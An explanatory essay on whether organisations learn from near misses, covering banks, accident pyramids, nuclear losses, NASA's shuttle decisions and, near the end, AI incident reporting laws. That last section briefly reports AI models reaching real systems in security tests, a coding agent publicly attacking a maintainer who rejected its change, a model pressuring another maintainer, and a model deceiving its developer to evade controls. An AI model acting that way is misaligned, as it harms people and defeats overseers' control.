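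The banks that did worst in 1998 account for most of the link. The worst fifth that year lost about 23 points a year more than the best fifth in the later crisis, or 17 points more after adjustments for size, borrowing and other differences. The banks in between did not clearly differ from the best. Fifty-one banks were in the worst third in both crises, compared with about 39 expected by chance. But more than half of the banks in the worst third in 1998 were not in the worst third the second time.

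Fahlenbrach and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. About 43% of the banks had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2006. The link should have been stronger at those banks if reckless chief executives caused both bad results, and weaker if chief executives had learned from 1998, but the difference was not significant. The link also did not reflect share prices in general, because banks' returns in an ordinary period in 1997 did not predict their losses in the later crisis.

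They also tested whether banks became overconfident because they remembered the recovery instead of the danger. Bank shares rose by 18% on average in the six months after their low point in 1998. Banks that recovered more strongly borrowed more in 2006, but they did not do significantly worse in the crisis that followed.

The link held only for the larger half of the banks, those with more than about $2 billion in assets. Small banks had lost just as much in 1998, but those losses did not predict how they did in 2007–2008. The link was no stronger at banks with more than $50 billion, where one would expect it to be strongest if large banks had felt less need to change because they were counting on a government rescue.

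The table compares the 51 banks that did badly twice with the rest. In a crisis, ordinary customers' deposits are usually more stable than short-term borrowing.

| Share of what the bank owed | Banks that did badly twice | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term borrowing, 1997 | 27% | 9% |
| Short-term borrowing, 2006 | 18% | 8.5% |
| Customer deposits, 1997 | 59% | 84% |
| Customer deposits, 2006 | 65% | 79% |

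The 51 banks may have learned something, because they relied less on short-term borrowing in 2006 than in 1997, though they still used twice as much as other banks. They had also grown faster than the others in the three years before each crisis, by 45% the first time and 70% the second. These differences do not fully explain why the same banks did badly again. Allowing for growth weakened the link between banks' performance in the two crises by about a quarter, and allowing for short-term borrowing hardly changed it.

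The study compares banks with one another, so it cannot show whether banks as a group learned from 1998. Even if every bank had halved its risk, the same banks would still have done worst. Some banks clearly tried to change. One Goldman Sachs executive wanted the firm never to depend on short-term funding again, and in 2004 he got permission to borrow for longer periods. Fahlenbrach and colleagues also accept that some banks may have bought assets that they thought were safer but that did unexpectedly badly.

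The missing banks could bias the result in either direction. If banks that failed to learn from 1998 were more likely to disappear before the end of 2006, the survivors should have learned more than banks in general, which would make the result more striking. But if rivals preferred to buy banks that had reformed, some of the banks that learned the most are missing from the sample.

### Near-failures at banks

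Banks seem to learn from one another's troubles. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, studied whether American commercial banks were more likely to survive after other banks had failed or nearly failed. Near-failures helped more than failures, and those in a bank's own area helped more than distant ones. A bank that recovers may be more useful to its neighbours because they can see what saved it as well as what went wrong. But banks also recover more often when the local economy improves, and a better economy would help their neighbours survive even if they learned nothing.

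Banks learned less reliably from their own near-failures. Kim, Kim and Miner (2009), in *Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience*, followed American commercial banks founded between 1984 and 1998. Experience of nearly failing and recovering made a bank more likely to fail until it had built up enough of that experience, after which it was more likely to survive. Experience of success followed the same pattern, and each kind of experience was more useful to banks that also had the other.

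Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a bank with only one or two such episodes can easily misjudge their causes and act on the mistake with great confidence. A manager at a small Californian bank told them that it had done unexpectedly well in its first years by lending to new immigrants. The bank kept concentrating on them, and he later decided the strategy had been quite risky.

Most large banks in 2007 had only one recent crisis like that of 1998 to learn from, so on this account they could easily have drawn the wrong lesson. The comparison is loose because Kim and colleagues studied young banks, while the banks that did badly again were mostly larger and older.

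### Severity, variety and the cost of change

A severe event does not guarantee that a firm will improve. The crisis of 1998 nearly destroyed some banks, and they did badly again. In Haunschild and Sullivan's data, airlines whose past events had been more severe generally had more accidents and incidents later, although the opposite was true of airlines with simple fleets. Yet fires or ice on the wings were enough to make airlines safer even when they did no serious harm. Like accidents, these near misses involved a danger that everyone already recognised.

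Varied experience seems to help more than repetition, both among the airlines Haunschild and Sullivan studied and among the banks that benefited from a mixture of successes and recoveries. But a firm cannot easily choose to have varied incidents, and one that has many of them may be badly run. Firms can get the same variety more safely by studying other firms' incidents, and airlines did improve after one another's accidents.

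The cost of change may explain much of the difference between airlines and banks, though none of these studies measured it. A crash badly hurts an airline's business, and the remedy is often a new procedure or a better part. The banks that did badly twice would have had to borrow less and grow more slowly. Fahlenbrach and colleagues point out that keeping the risky business may have been in shareholders' interests, if the expected profits were greater than the expected cost of another crisis. A bank that cut its borrowing in 1999 might have earned less than its rivals for eight years before it saw any benefit.

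## Accident statistics: do fewer small events mean fewer disasters?

Many companies judge their safety by counting minor injuries, because deaths and explosions are too rare to show a trend within a year or two. This assumes that small and large accidents rise and fall together. Statistics from mines, railways, building sites, airlines and nuclear plants suggest that this holds only when both kinds of accident have the same causes.

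### Heinrich's pyramid

The assumption goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who was an assistant superintendent at Travelers, an American insurance company, according to the trade magazine ISHN. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents that hurt nobody. These numbers form a triangle or pyramid when drawn as layers. Rebbitt (2014) writes in *Pyramid Power* that the pyramid has achieved almost cult-like status among safety professionals. Heinrich worked from about 50,000 incidents, but nobody can check the ratio because his data are no longer available.

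Yorio and Moore, in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, separate two ideas that people often treat as one, the ratio of minor to major accidents and the claim that both have similar causes. Managers who expect to halve major injuries by halving minor ones need the causes to be similar, because the ratio alone is not enough. Suppose a factory has 290 minor injuries in a decade, all from slippery floors, and ten major injuries, all from an old boiler, a ratio of 29 to 1. If managers resurface the floors and halve the slips, the ratio falls to 14.5 to 1, but the boiler is as dangerous as before. In later editions of his book, Heinrich described the accidents in his ratio as the same kind, but his followers often dropped this condition.

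### Tests of the pyramid

Yorio and Moore tested the pyramid using 2000–2012 data from 27,446 American mines, checking whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there the next. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year. The table gives the change in the odds of a fatal year for each extra incident the year before.

| Extra incident | Considered alone | Allowing for hours worked and other incidents |
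|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.6 times | 1.37 times |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | +10% | About +1% (not significant) |
| Injury needing only treatment | +19% | About +1% (not significant) |
| Near miss | +8% | +2% |

Much of the link in the middle column comes from mine size, since a mine with more workers has more accidents of every kind. Adjusting for hours worked may hide some of the real effect, so the true figure is probably between those in the two columns. Serious injuries were still a useful warning. After adjusting for hours, mines that lost more than 100 working days to injuries were 2.69 times as likely as mines that lost none to have a death the next year.

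The mines' small and fatal events had very different causes. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) found that roof falls made up 73% of near misses but only 9% of deaths. Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors, caused 29% of deaths but only 0.4% of near misses. Part of the difference comes from the reporting rules, which require mines to report an unplanned roof fall even if it hurts nobody, but not a truck that just misses a miner. A company could therefore cut its near misses sharply by supporting its roofs better, without making its trucks safer.

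The mine studies are also weak evidence about disasters. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine killed 29 people in 2010, but it counts as one fatal event, the same as an accident that kills one person. This stops one disaster from dominating the statistics, but the results then mostly reflect accidents with a single death.

Wright and van der Schaaf found in 2004 that small and large events on British railways had similar causes. They sorted causes into 21 types and compared near misses, events that damaged equipment, and events that injured or killed people. Only three types were significantly more common in some groups than in others. This is better evidence for the pyramid than a ratio of small to large events, because it compares their causes directly.

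Other statistics suggest the opposite. Saloniemi and Oksanen reported in 1998 that Finnish construction had more deaths in years with fewer accidents, with a correlation of about −0.8 between 1977 and 1991. But any two numbers that drift in opposite directions for 15 years will have a strong negative correlation, even if they are unrelated. Changes in how many minor accidents people reported could also have produced the correlation.

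Arnold Barnett, who later co-wrote the study of passengers' risk of death since 1968, compared major American airlines between 1990 and early 1996. In slides from NEXTOR (1997), an aviation research group, he gave the correlation between each type of event and passengers' risk of death. It was −0.10 for incidents, −0.29 for accidents and −0.34 for serious accidents. Airlines with more of these events were, if anything, slightly safer for passengers. If the sample had about ten airlines, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in three, so this is not good evidence that incidents make airlines safer. But if small events were a good guide to fatal ones, the correlations should have been positive, and leaving out the most trivial events should have raised them.

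Fatal crashes are too rare to be a reliable basis for ranking airlines. Barnett and Wang (2000), in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, estimated that a passenger who took a random American domestic jet flight every day would go about 19,000 years before dying in an accident. An airline's safety record over six years can easily be bad because of one crash or perfect because of luck.

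### The Texas City explosion

The best-known example of the danger of relying on injury rates is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005. Operators restarting a unit pumped liquid into a 170-foot tower for hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed less than 10 feet of liquid when the true level was more than 150 feet, and a separate alarm did not sound. The liquid overflowed into an old vent stack that opened into the air, and the vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. Everyone who died was in or near temporary trailers, some of which BP had put only about 120 feet from the stack.

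The US Chemical Safety Board published its report on the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2007. The refinery's injury rate had looked good before the explosion, even though three people died there in 2004, because such a rate counts a death the same as a cut that needs stitches.

The refinery had also received many warnings that an injury rate does not capture. Between 1994 and 2004, the same stack had released dangerous amounts of flammable vapour eight times. During most of the unit's startups in the previous five years, operators had filled the tower above the range of its gauge. A vapour cloud that blows away without catching fire injures no one, so it does not change the injury rate.

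A panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, examined all five of BP's American refineries and reported in January 2007. It distinguished personal safety, which means preventing accidents such as falls, from process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. Handrails and protective clothing help with personal safety, but preventing explosions requires working gauges, safer vents and enough maintenance. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of process safety, which gave the company "a false sense of confidence".

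One explosion cannot show how often a low injury rate hides a serious danger, but the panel found weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries, not just the one where the explosion happened. The explosion does not discredit every use of Heinrich's pyramid, because the earlier vapour releases shared causes with the disaster and BP could have learned from counting and investigating them. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, published a standard for counting leaks and other process failures separately from injuries.

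### Fewer nuclear accidents but a heavier tail

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) studied small and large accidents across the nuclear industry. They estimated the cost of 174 events since 1946, in 2013 dollars, and added $6 million for each death. Less costly events often go unrecorded, so the authors focused on those that cost at least $20 million. Even the smallest of these were therefore much more serious than the incidents most plants handle.

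These costly events became rarer relative to the number of reactors from the 1970s onwards. The rate dropped further after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, then levelled off at two or three a year per 1,000 reactors. The median cost also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the most expensive events became much more expensive. No event before 1980 had cost more than about $8 billion, while Fukushima cost an estimated $166 billion, about 60% of the total for all 174 events.

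Wheatley and colleagues fitted the losses after 1980 to a Pareto distribution, a formula for quantities that are usually small but occasionally enormous. The chance that an event costs more than x million dollars, given that it costs at least 20 million, is (x/20)^−α. A lower α means a heavier tail, in which events become rarer more slowly as their cost rises. They estimated α at about 0.55, which means that raising the cost threshold tenfold leaves 28% as many events above it (10^−0.55). If α were 2, it would leave only 1% as many.

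The table applies the formula to 1,000 hypothetical events that each cost at least $20 million.

| Cost of each event | Number of events | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $20–200 million | 718 | $44 billion |
| $200 million–2 billion | 202 | $125 billion |
| $2–20 billion | 57 | $353 billion |
| $20–200 billion | 16 | $995 billion |
| Over $200 billion | 6 | No finite average |

Across the first four rows, events become ten times as expensive with each row but only about 3.5 times rarer, so their total cost is 2.8 times as high. Preventing every event that cost less than $200 million would eliminate 72% of the events but less than 3% of the cost. An industry could therefore greatly reduce its number of accidents while hardly reducing its expected losses.

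The last row has no total because the formula sets no upper limit on costs. When α is 1 or less, larger disasters are not rare enough to offset their higher costs, so the average is infinite. Real losses must have some limit, but the average depends heavily on what that limit is. Wheatley and colleagues calculated an average of about $1.5 billion per event if no event can cost more than Fukushima, and $5.4 billion if the limit is ten times higher. A few decades of accident records are not enough to determine which is closer to the truth.

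### How much the nuclear figures prove

The tail can get heavier without disasters becoming more common. If an industry prevents half of its moderate accidents and none of its disasters, disasters become a larger share of its accidents but no more frequent. Nuclear power also had less operating time before 1980, about 2,000 reactor-years worldwide, compared with about 14,000 between 1980 and 2014. Three events in the later period cost more than $10 billion. If such events had been just as likely per reactor-year before 1980, the chance of having none by then would still have been about 65%.

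An earlier analysis by Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, first published in 2013, examined 99 events. It found that the rate of events fell by about 70% after Chernobyl, but the distribution of their costs did not change significantly, and its exponent stayed at about 0.7. Both studies found a heavy tail, so that finding is more reliable than the claim that the tail became heavier after Three Mile Island.

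Wheatley and colleagues accept that the industry probably reported more of its smaller events after Three Mile Island. That would lower the median even if plants were no safer, so it may explain part of the fall. It would not explain why costly events became rarer, because better reporting should have made them look more common.

The sample is small, with 44 events above $20 million before 1980 and 59 afterwards. But leaving out Fukushima would raise the estimate of the exponent α only from 0.55 to about 0.59, because the usual method uses the logarithms of the costs, which shrinks the difference between a large event and an enormous one. Fukushima's share of total losses is much more sensitive to its estimated cost, because the share is calculated from the costs themselves.

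Those costs are very uncertain. The preprint put Chernobyl at $32 billion, but in the published version, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017), Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. That is about 83% of the total, so Fukushima alone no longer made up 60%. The estimated cost of Three Mile Island also rose, from $2.8 billion in the preprint to $11 billion in a later list reproduced by Beyond Nuclear, an anti-nuclear group.

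Wheatley and Sornette, who had used the original data, made some of the strongest criticisms of them. They helped build a new database of about 900 events, described in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018), and called it much better than the old one. They also said that counting accidents at weapons plants and experimental reactors was misleading when measuring the safety of commercial nuclear power. The original list of the costliest events had included a 1957 fire at Rocky Flats, an American weapons factory.

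The new database raises the cost of Three Mile Island again, to between $110 billion and $225 billion, because it includes safety improvements that the accident prompted around the world. These improvements were expensive but useful, so it is debatable whether to count them as damage. Cost can be a poor measure of danger in other ways too. An earthquake at Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007 cost about $13–16 billion, mostly because the reactors were shut down, but it got the lowest rating on the international nuclear safety scale. An accident at a Japanese fuel plant in 1999 killed two workers and cost less than $300 million.

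The main result holds after these changes. Three accidents still account for about 80% of the costs in the new database. Estimates of how soon another disaster will happen are much less reliable. The preprint gave a 50% chance of an event as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and the published version changed this to 60–150 years. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) reports a standard error of about 50% for such estimates. None of them accounts for the safety improvements made since Fukushima.

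### Which events are worth counting

Fewer small incidents suggest a lower risk of catastrophe only to the extent that the two share causes. At a refinery, fewer vapour releases suggest that an explosion is less likely, provided that staff are still reporting them, whereas fewer hand injuries suggest only that workers' hands are safer. Counting events by cause and by how close they came to disaster is therefore more useful for judging the risk of disaster than adding them all together.

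The NRC's precursor programme already does this. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) used precursors to estimate that the risk of core damage at American reactors fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. This is better evidence of safety than a fall in minor injuries or in the median cost of accidents. But the NRC's models did not capture about 30% of the more important American precursors between 2000 and 2010.

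Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, combined a large database of precursors with risk models and attributed 95% of the risk to factors outside the plant. If they are right, a plant could eliminate every fault that begins inside it and still face almost all of its original risk.

External dangers can produce small warnings too, but any warning carries little weight in a simple count of events, because it adds only one to the total. The database of about 900 events identifies a forerunner for each of the three major accidents: the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 for Three Mile Island, the flood at Blayais in 1999 for Fukushima, and a 1975 accident at Leningrad for Chernobyl. The Leningrad reactor was the same basic type as Chernobyl's. A fuel channel lost its cooling water, the fuel was damaged, and radiation escaped for a month.

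## Experiments on how people judge near misses

A warning helps only if the people who see it take it as bad news. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University and several colleagues have spent years testing whether people treat near misses as bad news. They find that people who hear about a near miss that was harmless only by luck tend to take more risk than people who hear nothing.

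### The lucky spacecraft

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of an unmanned space mission. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a review and had not investigated a possible design flaw. Every participant read about the same decisions, but the endings differed. In one, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused trouble after launch, but the spacecraft kept sending data because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the mission failed.

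Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed. They could read exactly what the manager had done, so they did not have to rely on results. The lucky and unlucky managers had made the same mistakes with the same flaw, and their missions ended differently only because of the position of the sun.

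In a follow-up, participants drove a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to move or wait. They learned that a severe dust storm was almost certain and that driving through it had a 40% chance of wrecking a wheel. Dillon and Tinsley also told one group that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three-quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

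The first group may have been rational. Suppose the rover had survived three such storms. If each had a 40% chance of wrecking it, it would survive all three only about 22% of the time (0.6³), so a participant might reasonably suspect that 40% was too high. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation but concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability, which is harder to defend.

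### Insurance and evacuation

For *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) recruited members of the public and professionals in risk analysis and natural disasters. In one study, participants said how much flood insurance they would buy. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, people whose scenario included a lucky escape from flood damage chose less cover than those whose scenario did not, and some chose none. In the other study, participants said whether they would leave home as a possible hurricane approached, and those with an earlier lucky escape were less willing to go.

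The professionals made the same mistake as the public in both studies. People who analyse risk for a living should be the most likely to ignore an escape that has no bearing on the risk, so training alone would probably do little to prevent the mistake.

### Two readings of the same event

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, distinguish near misses by how people interpret them. A near miss is "resilient" when people conclude that their defences held, and "vulnerable" when they conclude that they were nearly hit. For example, if a storm brings down a tree that lands a metre from a house, an owner who decides that the house stands in a safe spot sees a resilient near miss, while one who thinks about who was asleep on that side sees a vulnerable one.

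The way a near miss is described can affect whether people find it reassuring or alarming. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley told some participants about a past hurricane that had done no harm, told others about one with obvious signs of harm, and told a third group nothing about a past hurricane. The first group was the least likely to take precautions, and adding the signs of harm made people more likely to take them.

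Sandman (2014), a consultant on risk communication, points out that people who hear about a vulnerable near miss are only about as careful as people who hear about none. Telling staff about a close call may therefore not make them more careful, and praising how well everyone coped may make them less so. Sandman makes an exception for very frightening events, such as Three Mile Island, which most of the public saw as an accident while industry spokespeople described it as proof that nuclear power was safe.

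Researchers have explained the effect of near misses in more than one way. Dillon argues in *Close encounters* that escaping harm makes the possible consequences seem milder but doesn't change how likely people think the event is. The 2015 experiment found that it made people more optimistic in general but didn't change their willingness to take risks. On either explanation, repeating the probability of a flood to people who have escaped one will probably do little.

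### When reassurance is rational

Surviving a near miss is sometimes good evidence of safety, but Sandman explains that this depends on what people already know. A worker who has no idea how often a practice ends in an accident can reasonably treat each escape as a sign that the practice is safer than it looks, while a safety engineer who knows the accident rate learns nothing reassuring from one more escape.

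Take a town with a sea wall that is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong wall fails in 1% of severe storms and a weak one in 25%, so the chance of failure in the next storm is 13%. If the wall survives a storm, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it is weak:

0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.43

Suppose also that inspectors find cracks in 60% of the weak walls that survive a storm, but in only 5% of the strong ones.

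| What the town has seen | Chance the wall is weak | Chance it fails in the next severe storm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 13% |
| It survived one severe storm | 43% | 11% |
| It survived five severe storms | 20% | 6% |
| It survived five storms at low tide, when either wall would have held | 50% | 13% |
| It survived one severe storm, and inspectors found cracks | 90% | 23% |

After the wall holds through five severe storms, the townspeople are right to worry less than half as much as before. After five storms at low tide, they have learned nothing about the wall, because the low tide kept the water out. If they feel as safe after the low-tide storms as after the severe ones, they are mistaking luck for protection and underestimating the risk by more than half. The last row matters most for institutions. The wall held but cracked, and because the cracks are much stronger evidence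 than its survival, the town should be almost twice as worried as it was at the start.

The old people in Hong Kong who put off vaccination during two quiet years had been safe because border controls kept the virus away, so those years were poor evidence of their risk in an outbreak. Sandman gives another example from hospitals, where nurses often see breaches of infection control that infect nobody and may conclude that the rules are stricter than necessary. That is a fair inference about ordinary germs but not about Ebola, which infected two nurses in Dallas in 2014.

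### Challenger and Columbia

NASA had warning signs for years before it lost two space shuttles. The design of the shuttle's booster rockets did not allow for any damage to their rubber seals, called O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one. Tests suggested that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal, so engineers and managers accepted the damage. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they analysed it and accepted that too.

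This was the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Each safe return helped people come to expect a departure from the design. Vaughan found that the staff had mostly followed NASA's procedures, so a search for rule-breakers would have missed the problem. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission on the accident, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

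The evening before Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold could stop the rings in the boosters' joints from sealing. The discussion focused on flights with damaged joints, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather. The commission that investigated the accident later included the undamaged flights. Joints of the kind that failed on Challenger had shown damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 300. NASA launched Challenger with its joints at around 30°F, and all seven crew members died.

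The original requirements for the shuttle's fuel tank likewise ruled out debris that could hit the spacecraft, but foam insulation came off on most flights. Dozens of missions came home safely, and NASA reclassified foam strikes from near misses to maintenance issues, according to PROFMEX's *How To Avoid Data Catastrophe*. While Columbia was in orbit in January 2003, engineers who knew that foam had hit its wing asked for photographs of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. In both cases, the people who were worried had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when those who thought it was safe should have had the burden of proof.

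The experiments help explain these decisions, as does the field study in which airlines improved only after near misses that were plainly dangerous. But participants read one story for ten minutes, while NASA's engineers studied the damage for years, wrote reports on it and defended their conclusions at formal reviews. Vaughan puts much of the blame on that process and on pressure to keep to the launch schedule, neither of which the experiments reproduce.

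### Attempts to correct the bias

Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014), in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, varied the messages people read before judging a project. Some messages stressed that people would have to answer for their decisions, some that the project mattered, and some that the organisation was averse to risk. In three studies, such messages made MBA students and NASA managers and contractors examine near misses more critically. The messages are easy to use, but harsher judgements on paper do not show that managers would delay a launch.

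Records of real missions suggest the same. According to the engineering magazine Design World, a study of anomalies on unmanned NASA missions between 1989 and 2010 found that the agency was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the projects. But leaders may talk more about safety just after a disaster, when staff are already alarmed, so it is hard to know how much the talk itself helped.

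Sandman would first show people that the behaviour causes accidents often enough to matter. He would then describe the near miss, emphasising luck rather than how well everyone coped. In the sea-wall example, the town would hear about the cracks and the tide before hearing that the wall held.

### Later studies and real storms

Much of the direct evidence comes from one group of researchers. In independent work, *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, Kirshner (2021) ran four studies with similar stories about project managers and natural disasters. He found that people who were thinking more abstractly judged a manager who avoided failure by luck more harshly. He argues that concrete thinking draws attention to the details of one case and away from how often such cases end badly.

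Researchers have since questioned the theory Kirshner relied on, which says that distant events make people think more abstractly. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* reports that many laboratories repeated four tests of the theory. Distance in time had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports that 19 of 20 published studies failed to replicate. Defenders reply in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that other large studies support the theory. The failed replications cast doubt on Kirshner's explanation, but they did not test whether near misses make people take more risk.

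*On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near‐misses* reports two experiments, with 51 and 104 participants, in which people felt luckier after a wheel of fortune stopped close to a large penalty. A fair wheel has no defences that a near-loss could reveal, so this feeling cannot be a sensible inference about resilience.

Evidence from real dangers is more mixed. In 2019, Hurricane Dorian threatened Florida but never made landfall there. De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, surveyed 871 residents as the storm approached and 255 of them again several months later, and found that their worry about flooding had fallen. But people naturally worry less once a storm has gone, and the researchers did not measure how worried residents had been before Dorian formed, so the survey cannot show that the escape left them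 complacent.

Dillon herself cites a study that found no such effect. In 1996 some people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran threatened soon afterwards, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions. A survey of agricultural students in Ireland, *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, found the reverse of the laboratory result. The 106 students who had had a close call on a farm in the past year generally saw farm work as more dangerous than the other students did. They may have been right, if the work they did was more dangerous. But almost being crushed by a tractor is also harder to mistake for a success than being missed by a hurricane that turns out to sea, because the danger is easier to see.

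### What a lone participant cannot show

Institutions have procedures that can correct their members' judgement. The NRC calculates how close each precursor came to damaging a reactor, whether or not the plant's staff feel reassured, and an airline's software flags a fast approach even if the pilots have forgotten it. Institutions also have incentives that can make the bias worse. A NASA manager who delayed a launch had to explain the delay to his superiors, whereas a participant in an experiment loses little by telling an imaginary rover to wait.

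The experiments also provide little evidence about how an institution's caution changes over ten years, as staff who remember being afraid retire and the record of safe flights gets longer.

The experiments also don't show how people who interpret an event differently reach a decision together. Dillon lists as a question for future research whose view prevails when some decision-makers think the defences held and others think disaster nearly struck. On the night before the Challenger launch, the booster company's engineers first persuaded their managers to recommend a delay. After NASA officials objected, the managers held a private discussion and reversed the recommendation.

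## AI incidents: what has been reported and what followed

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had reached real organisations' computers during security tests. Most of what the public knows about these events comes from the developers and testers. The laws on reporting AI incidents are new, and most apply only after someone has been badly hurt.

### Public databases

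The AI Incident Database is a public website where anyone can submit cases. By April 2026 its numbering had passed 1,370. The AIAAIC Repository and the AI Vulnerability Database work similarly, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches the news for incidents.

Wei and Heim think AI incident databases are a good first step but often lack the details needed to prevent a repeat. Most of the main contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, not from the companies that have those details. One entry describes a coding agent that researched a software maintainer and attacked him publicly after he rejected its proposed change. Nobody identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, so no developer could look for the cause. A few months later, a model in a British security test pressured another maintainer.

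### Legal duties to report

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of the most powerful models | Large developers of such models | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" |
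| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| Near misses | No, with one exception | Much as in California | No |

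*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually have to report an incident only after it causes harm. If thieves copy a model, for example, the developer does not have to report the theft until it leads to harm, and by then the harm may be happening somewhere the developer cannot see. California makes an exception for a model that deceives its own developer to get around its controls.

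It is too early to tell how well these duties work. California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027, and the European rules do not require the AI Office to publish the reports it receives.

### What older industries have that AI lacks

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and healthcare. They sorted the reporting systems by seven features, such as who reports, whether the law requires them to, whether they stay anonymous and what happens after a report. They then asked which designs might suit AI.

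A study of nine industries found that a single reporting system rarely works for both learning and punishment, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. Aviation avoided this problem by having NASA, rather than the regulator, collect the reports. Eight of the nine industries also have reporting systems other than independent databases, the kind AI mostly relies on.

In some fields, most of the useful information comes from near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A law that covered only major harm would have missed more than 99% of these incidents.

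Compulsory reporting also has weaknesses. Some American states excused companies from reporting thefts of encrypted data, and companies then did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

According to Wei and Heim, people working on AI had not agreed by 2025 on how to define, classify or investigate incidents, or how to check that a remedy had worked. Copying aviation may not be enough to fix this. American railways set up a confidential reporting scheme modelled on aviation's, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. AI developers compete hard, dislike sharing technical details and have almost no unions, which help run some of the schemes in aviation.

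Wei and Heim studied how reporting systems are designed but did not weigh the systems' costs against their benefits. Their comparison is a good guide to what AI reporting lacks, but it does not show how much harm better reporting would prevent.

### Which incidents would set off an alarm

Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten real cases. The criteria include whether AI contributed to the harm, how severe the harm was, whether it crossed borders and whether a near miss had revealed a weakness that other systems share. Under these criteria, five cases warranted international coordination and two warranted an alert to other countries. The other three qualified for neither, including an alleged plot to make the poison ricin in which AI's role was unconfirmed.

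The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events, such as a state-backed spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. They were harder to apply to harms that build up from many small events. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. A single image might count as moderate harm, so Gomez and colleagues could recognise the severity only by assessing the images together. California's law applies to single incidents and has no rule for assessing them together.

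One proposal borrows two ideas from other fields. The World Health Organization requires countries to report even one case of smallpox, without waiting to see how many people die, and a few types of AI event could trigger a report in the same way. For harms that never stop entirely, regulators could copy banks, which track fraud losses and raise the alarm when these exceed a set level.

Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria on a small sample of ten cases, using their own judgement. Their criticism of the laws is more convincing because it depends less on that test than on the legal wording. As of April 2026, they knew of no binding AI rule that required companies to report near misses. They also point out that developers usually hold nearly all the early evidence of a danger and have the least reason to report it.

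### Security tests that reached real systems

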